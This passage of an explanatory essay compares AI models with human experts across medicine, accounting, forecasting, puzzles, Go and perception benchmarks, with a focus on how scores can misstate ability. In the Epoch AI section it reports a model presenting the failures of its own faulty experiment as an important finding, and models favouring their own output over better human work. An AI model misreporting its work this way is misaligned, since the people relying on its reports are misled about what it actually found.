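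allenlimd adds that five of the six experiments took their physicians' scores from earlier publications, with different graders and in some cases different patients. The model's advantage was also small or absent where a long list didn't help, such as in spotting diagnoses too dangerous to miss. This pattern fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because the experiments differed in other ways too. A direct test would be to score the same Grey Matters answers again with deductions for unnecessary tests.

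None of this weakens the emergency result much, because the model and the physicians were tested on the same patients and marked by the same graders. But that result has other limits. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that models are good at integrating information that a physician has gathered, but not at examining a patient, hearing the hesitation in a voice or phoning around for missing facts. According to Michigan Public, he also doubted that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. And emergency doctors often don't need an exact diagnosis to decide who can wait, who needs treatment now and who can go home.

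### Choosing which tests to order

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, does more of the job because it has to ask for the information it uses. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" program that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in the physical exam, then which tests to order. After each result, it revises its theories and decides what to do next. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

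Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 22% when Microsoft allowed them no references and 36% when it allowed them textbooks and web search, according to *"Better Than Doctors"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report. Microsoft advertised the system as up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, based on the comparison with doctors who had no references. It was 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who had them.

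Even the second group was at a disadvantage. They were internists and general practitioners, and Park cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or to several doctors working together. A rheumatologist, for example, might immediately recognise a disease that a general practitioner has never seen. The 83% is impressive regardless of the comparison group, but the 47-point lead shows only that the system beats generalists on cases they would normally refer to others.

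The choice of cases also affects the results. Journals publish cases like these because they are unusual, so a system that flags rare diseases will often be right about them. In an ordinary clinic, the same tendency would send healthy people for tests. Microsoft also compared the system with doctors on emergency department cases, and Park reports that the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the results depend heavily on the underlying AI model and that the orchestrator's gains are limited in emergencies. These are presumably gains over the same model working alone, since the system still scored well above the doctors.

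Microsoft also counted the estimated cost of the tests, which discourages the indiscriminate ordering that Grey Matters allowed. By Microsoft's figures, MAI-DxO reached a diagnosis at between a third and a half of the cost of existing systems. But the study was a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied Brodeur's cases, to compare the system's recommendations with those of the doctors treating real patients.

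### Accounting and forecasting

The widest recent gap is in accounting. Mercor, a company that sells data for training AI, hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. It gave them four exercises in closing a company's books at the end of a month, which required finding the right numbers in the company's files, doing the calculations and producing a table of results. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the accountants averaged about 37%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. The model finished each attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The cost per requirement met was $0.21 for the model and $10.35 for the accountants.

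Mercor planned to measure how much AI would help the accountants, but dropped the plan because a model that scores 100% alone leaves no room for improvement. The lead is also recent. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%.

Barton gives a plausible explanation for the licensed accountants' low average of 37%. The exercises are simplified versions of tasks that Mercor wrote to defeat AI models, so they contain realistic requirements that are easy to overlook. The requirements also build on one another, so a single missed number can lose most of the points. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and knew nothing about the company beyond its files. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%.

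Lapses of attention lower the test score severely, so a model that reads every file with equal care has a great advantage. Meehl's formulas outperformed people in much the same way. Mercor has a commercial interest in how people see AI's abilities, but Barton is clear that the tasks tested what models do best and left out much of an accountant's job, such as talking to clients. Four exercises are also too few to show how often the model would fail on others.

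Forecasting makes for a cleaner contest. Nobody has to write the answer key, because events supply it, and a model can't have seen the answers in training if they haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the same kinds of question to AI models, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments. It grades them with a version of the Brier score:

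Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

*p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better.

In the institute's October 2025 results, adjusted for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. That is roughly the difference between always giving a 72% probability to the outcome that occurred and always giving it 68%. Models had already overtaken the public. The institute projected that they would catch the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. These results are more than a year old, and models have improved too much since then for the results to show who is ahead now.

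### Work the models still fail

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task, without help.

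In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper concludes that if a person had submitted the work, all of it would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

Some of the faults would worry a supervisor. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but drew a chart too crowded to read easily. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

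Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores, so the index did not reflect a large difference in how well they did this work. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on a task that involved analysing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

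"No task" is less final than it sounds. By October Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always be tasks that models fail. The standard is also the quality Epoch expects of finished work rather than a human baseline, since an employee's first draft, written without feedback, might miss it too.

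Evidence from paid work supports the same conclusion. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs test whether AI systems can complete real online freelance projects. The success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. The systems still fail to complete about five in six projects.

### How a model can beat the accountants and fail at Epoch

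These results are consistent because the two tests measure different things. Mercor asked whether a model did better than 12 people, most of whom did badly. Epoch asked whether the work was good enough to use. A model or a person can pass the first test and fail the second, since few employers would accept the accounts of someone who scored 37%.

The size of the task matters as well. The question, data, analysis, charts and conclusions of a research report all have to be right. Suppose a report has 20 requirements, and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently. The chance that the report has no faults is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. On a test that scored the requirements one by one, the same model would get 95%. A model can therefore improve at the parts for a long time before anyone can leave the whole task to it, and that change may then come quite suddenly. Epoch's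 chart-making task may be an early case of this.

The tests also differed in how much of the problem people had set up for the model. Brodeur's model received a record written by doctors and nurses, and the accounting model received a folder that contained the answer. At Epoch, a model had to decide what was worth finding out and notice when its own experiment had gone wrong. A mistake in either task, such as treating a faulty setup as a discovery, can make all the careful work that follows useless.

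People can still do better than machines at tasks with clear rules and scoring when the tasks involve long chains of decisions, where an early choice limits the later ones. In the video game Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards and plans many moves ahead, and it is always clear who has won. In six months, models went from struggling with the game to winning more than 90% of games at the basic level. But at the hardest level the best model wins 20% of its games, while Mantell and Stewart put the figure for top human players at about 85%.

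The business professor Ethan Mollick calls this uneven pattern "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that even this standard leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

### The dispute over doctors

People have argued most directly about how much of a job these scores cover in medicine. On August 17, 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion article by former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and their co-authors. They claimed that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. As Owens (2026) recounts in *Doctors argue their role in the age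 of AI*, they expect AI to be ready to handle some medical workflows, and maybe many, without a doctor by 2030. They also argue that keeping a doctor involved in decisions made with AI may make the results worse.

Ten days earlier, in a press release headed "don't call it doctor", the American Medical Association (AMA) had distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Its chief executive, John Whyte, applied the same distinction to the *JAMA* article. He told Owens that he did not consider someone who merely carries out a diagnostic test to be practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. A framework that the AMA released that week lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible oversight of the technology as a physician's lasting responsibilities.

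Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, objected in *On Straw Men and Doormen*. The title recalls the advertising executive Rory Sutherland's "doorman fallacy", in which a hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door and replaces him with an automatic door. The hotel loses the person who also hailed taxis, watched the entrance and knew the guests by name. The equivalent mistake in medicine would be to treat a list of five tasks as the whole of a doctor's work.

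Emanuel and Baker-Butler returned to the subject in September with *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026), published in the health news outlet STAT. The headline claim is bolder than the *JAMA* claim because it compares AI with doctors who already use AI, but more modest because it covers only "some" tasks.

The studies above support the five claims unequally. Diagnosis has the best support, because Brodeur and colleagues used real records and found the model at least as good as experienced doctors. The evidence on choosing tests comes from Microsoft's simulation, which counted costs but not the effects on patients. Gathering information is harder to judge. Rodman thinks models are very good at questioning a patient, but people still do the physical exam and make the phone calls. The support for treatment is weaker still because it rests largely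 on Grey Matters, whose marking was generous. For chronic disease, none of these studies followed patients for months or years to see whether the machine's advice kept them well. Trials could settle these questions, and a result contrary to the AMA's expectations would seriously weaken its case that doctors have to stay involved.

The other part is about what a doctor is for, which accuracy scores can't settle. Emanuel and his co-authors could be right about all five tasks, and Whyte could still say that they had left out the practice of medicine. But if the definition of the job shifts to whatever machines can't yet do, no result could count against his position. The AMA also has an obvious interest in a definition that keeps physicians at the centre.

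Some of what Whyte wants to protect can still be tested. If a patient is more likely to take her pills because she trusts the doctor who prescribed them, a trial that measured her health would detect the effect, though a test of diagnoses would not. Other parts are a matter of preference. A patient may want a person to tell her that she has cancer, however accurate the machine is, even without evidence that this improves outcomes.

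## Does an equal or higher score show an equal ability?

A hospital that reads how well a model diagnosed 76 patients in Boston wants to know how well the model would diagnose other patients. The Boston score is useful to the hospital only as evidence of an ability that carries over to them. Cognitive scientists call the observed score performance and the underlying ability competence. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student does well in an exam by cheating, or understate it, as when a student who knows the subject panics and does badly.

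In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a person knows, from performance, which is what they do. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines should separate the two as carefully as psychologists who study infants and animals do. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers showed them puppet shows in which an object floated without support, the babies stared longer, apparently in surprise. They had some grasp of how objects fall, but their poor motor control had hidden it.

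Making allowances can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. So researchers taught one of them American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability for language itself.

Firestone wants similar allowances for machines. Image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes it less odd that they confidently labelled some patterns of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Firestone thinks that some other differences do reflect a difference in ability. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching,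 but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning rather than stored knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. After the 2024 ARC competition, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of one set of these puzzles, while people had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

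*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models solve such puzzles using the ideas Chollet meant to test. The study used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the puzzles both as images and as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. They had to produce the final grid and state their rule in words. People recruited online had done the same with images in an earlier study.

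The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit all the examples. One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid, and Claude proposed this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong final grid. o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which didn't fit all the examples.

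An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured squares and has to name the colour in the middle. The text version writes each colour as a number. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and take the one with the second smallest number. For red, grey, cyan, written as 2, 5, 8, each colour appears once, so the rule gives grey, which is correct. For grey, red, cyan, the rule still gives grey, but the middle colour is red. Claude got the real puzzle right because the numbers happened to be in an order that suited the rule. A person looking at the coloured squares sees no numbers and could not have used this shortcut.

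The table shows how often o3 and the human participants produced the right grid and the intended rule. The model had no software tools in these runs. The last two columns combine the paper's figures for right and wrong grids.

| | Right grid | Right grid and intended rule | Intended rule, with or without the right grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 53% | 55% |
| People, images | 73.0% | at least 54% | not recorded |
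| o3, images | 5.6% | 3% | 30% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 produced the correct grid four percentage points more often than people did. But only 68% of its correct grids came with the intended rule, while 22% came with an unintended rule and 9% with an incorrect one. For people, 74% of the correct grids came with the intended rule and 7% with an unintended or incorrect one. The remaining 19% had no rule or one too unclear to classify. If people had found the intended rule for those grids as often as for the rest, they got both the grid and the rule right on about two thirds of the puzzles, compared with 53% for o3. When the intended rule is also required, o3 therefore trails people by up to 14 points.

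The wording of the rules is consistent with this. People wrote more often about objects and shapes, and models more often about cells, rows and numbers. Beger and colleagues also ran a small follow-up with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles and the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, which leaves the puzzle unchanged. The model's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the original puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder ones. The change should have had little effect on a solver that had grasped the ideas. Most likely, the model had become used to the digits in training.

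The main study has several weaknesses. Its models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Classifying a rule takes judgement, although four people who independently classified the same 192 rules agreed on about 85% of them. When the researchers ran a sample of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases, so the shares describe general tendencies and not a fixed method for each puzzle. Nobody tested people on the text version, where they might also have used number shortcuts. Finally, a model may not have reached its answer by the rule it stated, although over 90% of the grids that the researchers checked matched the stated rule.

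The people who cited ARC scores claimed that models had a general ability to form abstractions. Solving a task with a rule that fails when someone rearranges three squares is poor evidence of that ability. Using an unintended rule is not a mistake in itself, and whether a method deserves less credit for being unlike a person's is a separate question.

### Ability behind a low score

With images, the same study shows the opposite error, because scoring only the grids understates o3's ability to reason about the puzzles. o3 produced the right grid for only 27 of the 480 puzzles (5.6%) but stated the intended rule for about 146, so for more than a hundred it had worked out what to do and then failed to do it. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. When o3 could write and run code, which let it analyse the image with other software, it got 29.2%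 of the grids right and found the intended rule for 40.0%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated seeing from reasoning more directly, using three other sets of visual puzzles. They first had a model describe each image separately, so that the descriptions could not give away any pattern across images. A model then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions, and scored much higher than the same model given only the images. When a strong model wrote the descriptions, a weaker model scored close to the strong one. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to misread images.

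Even a formatting requirement can hide an ability. On the text puzzles, Claude scored 60.2% under the official ARC rules, which reject a correct grid for formatting errors such as misplaced commas. When Beger and colleagues accepted other formats, its score rose to 72.5%, almost the same as people's.

How much a hidden ability matters depends on what someone needs the model for. An engineer who knows about the ability can work on the model's vision rather than its reasoning, but a customer who needs a system to read diagrams still gets the right answer only about one time in twenty.

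Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a machine's failure always shows a lack of ability. People who make this mistake overlook auxiliary factors, meaning anything that lowers the score without being part of the ability under test. Researchers routinely look for such factors when people or animals fail, but much less often when language models do. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this is partly because researchers reasonably want to avoid crediting models with human abilities too easily.

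One example comes from tests of grammar. In "The dog that the cats near the door are watching is asleep", the verb "is" has to agree with "dog", despite the plural noun "cats" in between. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. In a 2023 retest, Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the models' prompts to make the preparation more comparable. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had been given, which suggests that the original difference had come largely from the preparation.

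The same caution applies to people. Participants in Kang and colleagues' visual experiment probably missed tiny details because they could not zoom in.

But if researchers could blame every failure on something other than a lack of ability, no failure would be evidence against a machine's ability. Millière and Rathkopf's discussion suggests two checks. Removing the suspected obstacle should raise the score, and the obstacle should be separate from the ability being tested. Lampinen's retest passes both, because the score rose and knowing what an experimenter wants is not part of knowing grammar.

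Other cases are harder to settle. Language models had matched people on puzzles that ask for the next step in a pattern of letters, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without software tools. Giving a model those tools would show whether counting was the obstacle, but not whether counting is separate from the ability to reason by analogy, because finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order is arguably part of seeing the analogy.

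### How a Go expert beat a superhuman program

A high score can be misleading even when it rests on far more evidence than a puzzle set with a few hundred items. KataGo, a freely available program for the board game Go, has played enormous numbers of games and is stronger than any human champion. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that an opponent trained against KataGo beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games, although KataGo was examining about 4,000 positions before each move.

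The opponent trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It first learned to trick a version without look-ahead into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and retrained the opponent, it found a better one. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before losing the ring.

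Amateurs easily beat this opponent, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and learned the trick without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

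The explanation lies in the difference between average strength and worst-case strength:

- average strength = Σ (share of games against opponent *i* × win rate against opponent *i*)
- worst-case strength = the lowest win rate against any opponent

If one opponent in 10,000 uses the ring trick and always wins, the program's average win rate falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which no ordinary test would detect. But an opponent who knows the trick can use it in every game. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

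The contest was arguably unfair, since no human champion has to face an opponent that has practised against a frozen copy of him. It therefore doesn't show that people have no such weaknesses. But the expert won without such a copy at the board, and the trick relies on a mistake that people easily learn to avoid. A champion who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game, while a fixed program will make the same mistake again.

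Looking further ahead helped KataGo only partly. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three stronger defences.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first, adding positions with the ring trick to the program's training. The improved program never lost to the original opponent. The researchers then trained new opponents against it, and one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, set to examine about 65,000 positions per move. Another used an unrelated trick that makes the program repeatedly give away two stones for nothing.

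For the second defence, the researchers alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The resulting version of KataGo almost always beat the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The final attacker from the nine rounds held up better when the defender examined more positions, and still won 42% of its games at about 65,000 per move.

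The third defence replaced the type of neural network KataGo uses, in case that type was bad at judging large shapes. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. That left the training method as a likely cause, because a program that learns only by playing itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

The defences did make attacks take more computation to develop, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. But in 2024, none of their programs was as hard to trick as a person. They had expected Go to be an easy case, because the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place a stone or pass.

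Average accuracy matters less when someone can choose cases to make the system fail. It is a reasonable starting point for judging a diagnostic model, because patients' illnesses aren't chosen to mislead it, although rare conditions still need checking. A bank's fraud detector faces people who look for its mistakes and repeat whatever works, so a higher average score than a human investigator's gives little assurance.

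### Tests that people find easy and machines find hard

Some researchers build tests around abilities that people have and machines seem to lack, instead of searching for weaknesses after a machine has won. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of the ARC series as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The series now has three versions, and the original puzzles have been renamed ARC-AGI-1.

Most AI methods scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series. After o3's success, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%.

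The foundation doubts that scores on these two versions still measure what it intended. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 matched digits to the correct ARC colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model's training data evidently included many such puzzles. A company can also use a model to generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not.

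ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with simple games. The player sees a coloured grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the machine takes, and *h* is the number taken by a typical player among people who finished the level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits how much a machine can gain by taking fewer actions than the player.

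At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, while the foundation reported that humans could solve every game. This human baseline is closer to what a small group can do than to what a typical person can, because ten people tried each game and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. At least six finished many of the games, but a person picked at random would probably fail some games and score below 100%.

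Six months later, most of the gap had closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, which lets a model keep notes from one turn to the next. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, or harness (the software that connects a model to a task). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The foundation measured its score on the standard setup at 70.3%.

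The dispute over whether 100% or 70.3% better measures the model's ability is about performance and competence. The foundation favors a standard setup because human players arrive without preparation, and because a custom setup can contain its designers' ideas about how to win. It had seen this with Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a version of one game without a custom setup and 97.1% with one, but 0% on another game either way. On the other side, a setup that merely suits the way a model stores its notes is like giving a student pen and paper, and withholding it would be auxiliary oversight. The way to decide is to examine what the adapted setup contains and try it on unrelated tasks. If it helps there too, the 30-point difference probably reflects an ability that the standard setup had hidden.

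On either figure, the result refutes the claim, reasonable in March, that leading models could not work out the goal of an unfamiliar game by trying things. It does not show that the models can do everything else people can do when they explore something new. The designers chose these games because they expected them to be hard for machines, so the games covered one known weakness. Companies then had months to work on that weakness and could also train on similar games, which no standard setup can rule out.

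Other evidence about the same model supports this caution. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the perfect score and users' complaints about the model's failures. The model also fell short of the employee standard on every task in Epoch AI's November trial, where it again had to work out what mattered.

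## Do machines make the same mistakes as people?

Suppose a doctor and a model each misdiagnose 10 of the same 100 patients. Both are 90% accurate, but they may be wrong about different people. If they misdiagnose the same 10, replacing the doctor with the model would fail the same patients. If the two groups don't overlap, the switch would help 10 people and harm 10 others, and a doctor who reviewed the model's diagnoses could catch many of its errors.

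### Counting shared errors

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency, a measure of the extent to which two decision-makers are right and wrong on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. It uses Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic from 1960 for agreement between people who rate the same things. Here, two decision-makers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong.

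Some agreement is due to chance. If the person's accuracy is *p*, the model's is *q* and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share *pq* of the cases and both wrong on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). So:

expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the doctor and the model, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The table shows κ for different numbers of shared errors when both are 90% accurate.

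| Errors they share | Cases on which only one is wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

If the model and the doctor share one error, κ is zero, because chance alone would produce that overlap. The model errs on a tenth of all patients, so it should err on about one of the 10 the doctor gets wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret other values. When two decision-makers are equally accurate, κ is the share of cases on which one might as well have copied the other's result, right or wrong. At 0.67, the model behaves as if it had copied the doctor's result on two thirds of the patients and been right or wrong independently on the rest.

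In the 2014 ImageNet comparison, the first annotator and GoogLeNet had 30 errors in common, compared with about five expected by chance. That makes κ about 0.30, so they found some of the same pictures hard, though most of their errors were separate.

### How closely vision models match people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested people and 16 image-recognition networks on pictures they expected to be difficult. Some were line drawings or silhouettes, and others had the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories.

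On the pictures with mismatched textures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was also 0.07 between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. κ between the two networks was 0.71, so CORnet-S made errors much like those of ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably recognise objects in different ways.

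One objection is that κ depends partly on accuracy. Suppose a person gets 30 pictures wrong out of 100 and a model gets 10 wrong. Even if all 10 are among the person's 30, κ is only 0.41. A model that makes no errors always gets a κ of 0 with a person who makes some. In the silhouette test, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, a gap that alone would cap κ at about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low values in the 2020 study at least partly to such differences in accuracy.

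Small samples are also a problem. Klein and colleagues re-examined a later comparison of people with 52 models and calculated the uncertainty that earlier work had left out. People still matched one another better than models matched people, but the margins of error were too wide to separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend using at least 1,000 cases that are hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%.

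Newer models' errors are closer to people's. *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45, and the best match in the HumanVQA experiment was about 0.4. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on silhouettes that ten people had labelled. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched people's errors as well as people matched each other's. The test had just 80 silhouettes, so the exact ranking is doubtful by Klein's standard. Still, accuracy was a poor guide to resemblance across the whole group, since in 37% of pairs the more accurate model's errors were less like people's.

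There is less evidence about language. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and language models make mistakes on similar questions in everyday reasoning. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that the models made different types of mistakes on abstract puzzles in roughly the same proportions as people. That is a weaker resemblance, because people and models could make the same types of mistakes on different puzzles.

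### Easy questions that models get wrong

Leading models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they still fail some questions that most adults can answer in a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in November, collects 544 such questions. To answer one, a model has to look at some coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. To answer another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

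The questions come in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The writers looked for weaknesses, keeping an original only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They screened the variants in a similar way.

To check that the questions were easy for people, four people independently tried each of 315 candidate originals, with pen and paper but no calculator or web search. They answered 80.3% correctly. The researchers then dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original, and another 115 because an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. People answered 90.8% correctly on the remaining 136 originals, partly because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest.

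Eighteen models tried every prompt six times, without tools. From those attempts the researchers calculated two kinds of score. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* are right. If a model gets *c* of its *n* attempts right:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If a model is right on five of six attempts, any four of those attempts include at least three right answers, so pass@4 is 1. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four attempts, and only C(5, 4) = 5 of them leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third. The model can solve the problem, but it will usually fail to give four right answers in a row.

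Multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 attempts succeed. The reliability gap is the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds minus the chance that all of them do. The table shows results for the top five models and two others.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts in a family | Reliability gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
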